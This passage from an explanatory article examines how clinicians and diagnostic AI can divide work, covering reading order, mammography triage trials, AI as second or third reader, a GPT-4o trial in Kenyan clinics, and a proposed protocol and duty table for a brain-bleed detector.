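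The AI also has to assess the case before it receives the clinician's diagnosis, or it can't provide a separate opinion. Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had not.

It is uncertain whether answering before seeing the AI's advice takes longer. Physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) describes a radiology experiment, run with the veterinary imaging company Antech, in which making a provisional decision did not lengthen the work. Participants who decided first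 found the AI's advice less useful.

The better reasons for an independent first read are that the radiologist keeps practising unaided detection and the hospital has a record of what she saw. The hospital can then distinguish a bleed she missed from one she found but dropped because the software had not flagged it. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had worked this way. When the AI's marks are visible from the start, the radiologist still has to explain her report, but no one, including her, can tell how much the marks influenced it.

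### Sorting scans by risk

AI can also determine how much human attention each scan receives. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the best test of this arrangement, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

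*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The researchers decided in advance to accept the new method only if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the method passed. The trial can't show how much of the extra detection came from sorting the scans and how much from marking them.

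Other screening programmes have found more cancers with AI too. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for Germany and Denmark, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* for South Korea.

| Programme | Design | Role of the AI | Cancers found per 1,000 screens, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised trial | Sorted scans and marked findings | 6.4 and 5.0 |
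| PRAIM, Germany | Observational study | Tagged scans as normal or in need of attention | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Prospective cohort | Marked findings for a single reader | 5.7 and 5.0 |
| Denmark | Before and after AI | Supported double reading | 8.2 and 7.0 |

Only MASAI randomly assigned women to AI. Something else may have changed in Denmark between the two periods, and the German groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

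*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The tag is meant to speed up reading, but a cancer on a wrongly tagged scan also gets less attention as a result.

Under this arrangement, a radiologist can be held responsible for the scans she reads, but whoever sets the cut-off should be responsible for how many readers each scan gets. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the psychologist Michael Bernstein explains that when a system leaves low-scoring scans unread, a more cautious cut-off means fewer missed abnormalities but more scans for people to read.

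### A second reader and a third opinion

In the remaining arrangement, the clinician and the software read separately and another clinician settles their disagreements. ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective trial in breast screening, tested several combinations on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09) and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

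The trial also tested AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them, and this worked better than double reading alone. Strong and colleagues cite a study of brain bleeds in which AI performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists.

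*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that arbitration can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. If the AI and the human readers all miss the same finding, there is no disagreement, so nobody asks for a third opinion.

This arrangement saves time if the software replaces one of two human readers, as in breast screening, but takes more time where a single radiologist now reads each scan, because someone has to settle the disagreements. It is also the fairest arrangement when something goes wrong, because the first reader answers for her own reading, the arbitrator answers for the final decision, and the hospital has a record of what each of them knew.

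### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Few trials have tested language models in live care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report one from 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to use an electronic record with or without GPT-4o. The model checked the officer's entries and returned advice with a green, yellow or red signal. The officer could accept or ignore the advice.

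In the main analysis of 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit was probably modest. The notes improved, and expert reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate when the officer had the model (odds ratio 1.74). Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the model.

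The officers' response to red signals is more troubling. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of them and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716. In at least 439 cases, then, an officer did not fully follow sound advice and had no good reason. That is the number left after subtracting from the 716 all 195 cases of fully followed advice and all 82 cases of neutral or unsafe advice.

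In this trial, the software served as a second reader, and clinicians judged its advice about their own work without a third opinion. A colleague might have accepted more of the sound advice, but the trial didn't test that, and a small clinic may not have a colleague available.

An American study went further and let the AI talk to patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took patients' histories and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss at urgent care appointments. Safety supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The study had no comparison group. A clinic that supervised every conversation this way would also save little staff time.

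### When the software is more accurate than its reviewer

If an AI system is better than the clinician who checks it, the checking can make diagnoses worse. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer overturns a share *x* of its right answers and corrects a share *y* of its wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if

$$\frac{y}{x} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For review to improve accuracy, the reviewer has to be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one when the AI is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely when it is right 95% of the time. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses and 6–9% of its right ones, so they were at most 12 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. At those rates, review would do harm if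 the AI were right in more than about 92% of cases, or at a lower accuracy if some of the radiologists' replacement diagnoses were also wrong.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol therefore argue for separating the roles. According to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, they favour sending some cases to AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both. The German researchers modelled a version of this by assuming that nobody read the 56.7% of mammograms the software tagged as normal. Recalls would have fallen by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, which is nearly all of the gain achieved when radiologists read everything.

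One reply is that a good average can hide poor performance on rare cases. For example, a radiologist who opens the scan may notice a tumour that a bleed detector would not flag. Another is that conditions change, as they did with the unfamiliar scanner, so an AI that was better than its reviewers last year may not be better now.

Third, patients may not want a diagnosis from software alone. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) cites a survey of men having prostate MRI scans. Most readily accepted AI working with a radiologist, but support for AI alone was modest and depended on the AI clearly outperforming clinicians. Koshmanova and colleagues found that, among the Belgian patients who were hesitant or unwilling to have AI used in their diagnosis, the most common serious concern was losing the human connection (52%).

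None of these replies shows that a clinician must review every result. A hospital can deal with rare cases by having a clinician look at the scan whenever the symptoms don't fit the AI's answer. It can detect changed conditions more reliably by pooling results than by asking each radiologist to stay alert. And it can offer patients a human reading without requiring one for everyone.

Routine review of an AI's results should therefore end only for a particular task, and only after a trial in similar patients has shown that the AI does at least as well alone as with a reviewer. The hospital should still have people read a sample of the results, and the AI's maker should accept liability for any that are wrong. Few tasks meet that standard yet. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar himself says "we're not there yet" about general systems that could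 do the work of a senior trainee.

The bleed detector in the stroke example certainly doesn't meet it, since about half of its flags are wrong.

### A protocol for the head scan

For a suspected stroke, the best choice is for a radiologist to read the scan independently first, with the software as second reader and another radiologist to settle disagreements. The first radiologist reads the whole scan and records whether she sees a bleed and where. The system shows her the software's output only after she has recorded her findings. It stores her entry, the output, the software version and the times, along with any later change to the report and the reason for it.

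Triage complicates this, because a clinician who sees that a scan has been moved up the queue can tell that the software flagged it. The hospital can avoid the problem by putting every scan for suspected stroke at the top of the list.

To estimate the extra work, suppose the radiologist finds 86% of bleeds unaided, as the first readers in Stockholm did, and reports a bleed on 1% of scans that have none. The 1% figure is invented. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, the 2,000 scans divide as follows.

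| Who sees a bleed | Scans | Scans with a bleed | Who looks again | Who decides what the report says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 78 | 77 | Nobody, if both marked the same place | First radiologist |
| Only the software | 107 | 13 | First radiologist, then a second | Second radiologist |
| Only the radiologist | 27 | 9 | Second radiologist | Second radiologist |
| Neither | 1,788 | 1 | Nobody at the time | First radiologist |

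When the radiologist and the software both detect a bleed, the radiologist checks that the software marked the same place. If it marked a harmless calcium deposit and she saw blood elsewhere, the software's result doesn't support her finding, and a second radiologist should review the scan. Otherwise, she reports the bleed and the stroke team withholds the clot-dissolving drug.

**When only the software flags a bleed**, about one in eight scans contains one. The first radiologist looks at the marked area and records what she thinks it is. She shouldn't have the final word, because she would be judging a challenge to her own reading, as the Kenyan officers were. The second radiologist reads the scan before learning who reported what.

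When only the radiologist sees a bleed, the software's failure to flag the scan doesn't justify changing the report. But on these figures two-thirds of such findings are false alarms, and acting on one could deny the drug to a patient with a clot. The team withholds the drug while the second radiologist reads the scan.

**Neither sees a bleed.** The radiologist reports the scan as clear, and the team can give the drug if nothing else rules it out. This happened to the patient in the original example, who died. The protocol's only immediate protection against it is the full first reading. The estimate of one missed bleed is also optimistic. If the ten bleeds the software misses are the ones people find hardest, and the radiologist finds only half of them, five patients have a bleed that nobody reports. Patients who receive the drug usually have another scan about a day later. If that scan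 shows blood, a radiologist should reread the first one to find out whether the blood was already there.

In a hospital that scans 2,000 patients a year, the two kinds of disagreement add up to 134 scans, or two or three a week. If the second radiologist also found 86% of the disputed bleeds, the hospital would report about 96 of the 100 bleeds instead of 86. The real gain would be smaller, because disputed bleeds are harder to see.

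A stroke patient can't wait long for a second opinion. If no second radiologist has answered within five minutes, the stroke doctor should decide whether to give the drug, knowing that the readings conflict. A small hospital may need to share an on-call radiologist with other hospitals at night.

The protocol as a whole is untested, but some of its steps are better supported than others. The breast screening trials support separate readings, with a human deciding when they disagree, and the emergency scan study supports separate readings for brain bleeds. The experiment with accountability cues gives a little support for prompting clinicians when they disagree with the AI. Hiding the first two opinions from the second radiologist, setting the five-minute limit and choosing who decides are matters of judgement.

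### Duties before, during and after use

A radiologist can follow this protocol only if others have done their part. Cano Abadía and Goisauf find broad agreement in the literature that responsibility should depend on each participant's role, and some of the papers they review recommend an explicit division of labour, backed by oversight and logs. The table shows one such division for the bleed detector.

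| Stage | Who | Duty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Developer | Disclose the scanners, patients and threshold behind its test results | Evidence that disclosure is often poor |
| Before | Hospital | Test the software on its own scans and with its own radiologists | Evidence that accuracy varies; benefit of local tests is a judgement |
| Before | Clinician | Learn the local error rates and the software's known weaknesses | Judgement |
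| During | Developer | Announce every update before it takes effect | Evidence that versions differ |
| During | Hospital | Keep the readings separate and provide a second radiologist | Trials in breast screening |
| During | Clinician | Read every scan in full and record a first judgement | Evidence for full reading; mixed evidence on the order |
| After | Developer | Correct faults and warn every hospital that uses the software | Judgement |
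| After | Hospital | Compare flags with final reports and investigate errors | Judgement |
| After | Clinician | Report errors and explain them to the patient or family | Judgement |

**Local testing.** The hospital can run the software on old scans with confirmed diagnoses, then on new scans without showing anyone the output. A year's scans would contain about 100 bleeds. If the software found 90 of them, its true sensitivity at that hospital would probably lie between 82% and 95%. A test that precise is enough to reject a product that finds only 61%. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that tests should measure physicians working with AI, since that is how hospitals use it. So the hospital should also have some of its radiologists follow the whole protocol on the old scans.

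**Monitoring updates.** A new version can change the division of work without anyone intending it. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of a mammography system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. Under the Swedish rule, the share of those cancers going to one reader instead of two would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. This update was an improvement, but another could send more cancers to one reader or many more healthy women's scans to two. The hospital should therefore repeat its local test on each new version before it affects any patient.

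**Telling the patient.** Patients often can't tell that AI has been involved. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a woman in the Swedish programme would notice no difference, because the software is used only after her mammogram. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite a survey in which many people wanted to know if a computer had predicted a future disease for them. In the Belgian study, some patients wanted more information so they could take part in decisions, while others preferred to rely on their physician.

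A short notice for everyone, with more detail on request, would suit both groups. A screening invitation could say that software helps to read the images, how accurate it is and who makes the final decision. If the software can clear a scan alone, the invitation should say so plainly and explain how to ask for a human reading. A stroke team has no time to explain this before treatment, so the hospital should include it in the information it gives patients and families afterwards. After an error, the family should hear what the software showed and what the radiologist had recorded before seeing it, whether or not they ask about AI. These suggestions are judgements, because the surveys show what people say they want, not which kind of notice serves them best.

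**Reviewing errors.** A named person at the hospital should investigate every bleed that the software or the first radiologist missed, even if the patient was not harmed, and report the software's misses to the developer. The radiologist catches about nine of the ten bleeds that the software misses in the 2,000 scans, so a hospital that investigated only when a patient was harmed would learn of one of those misses at most.
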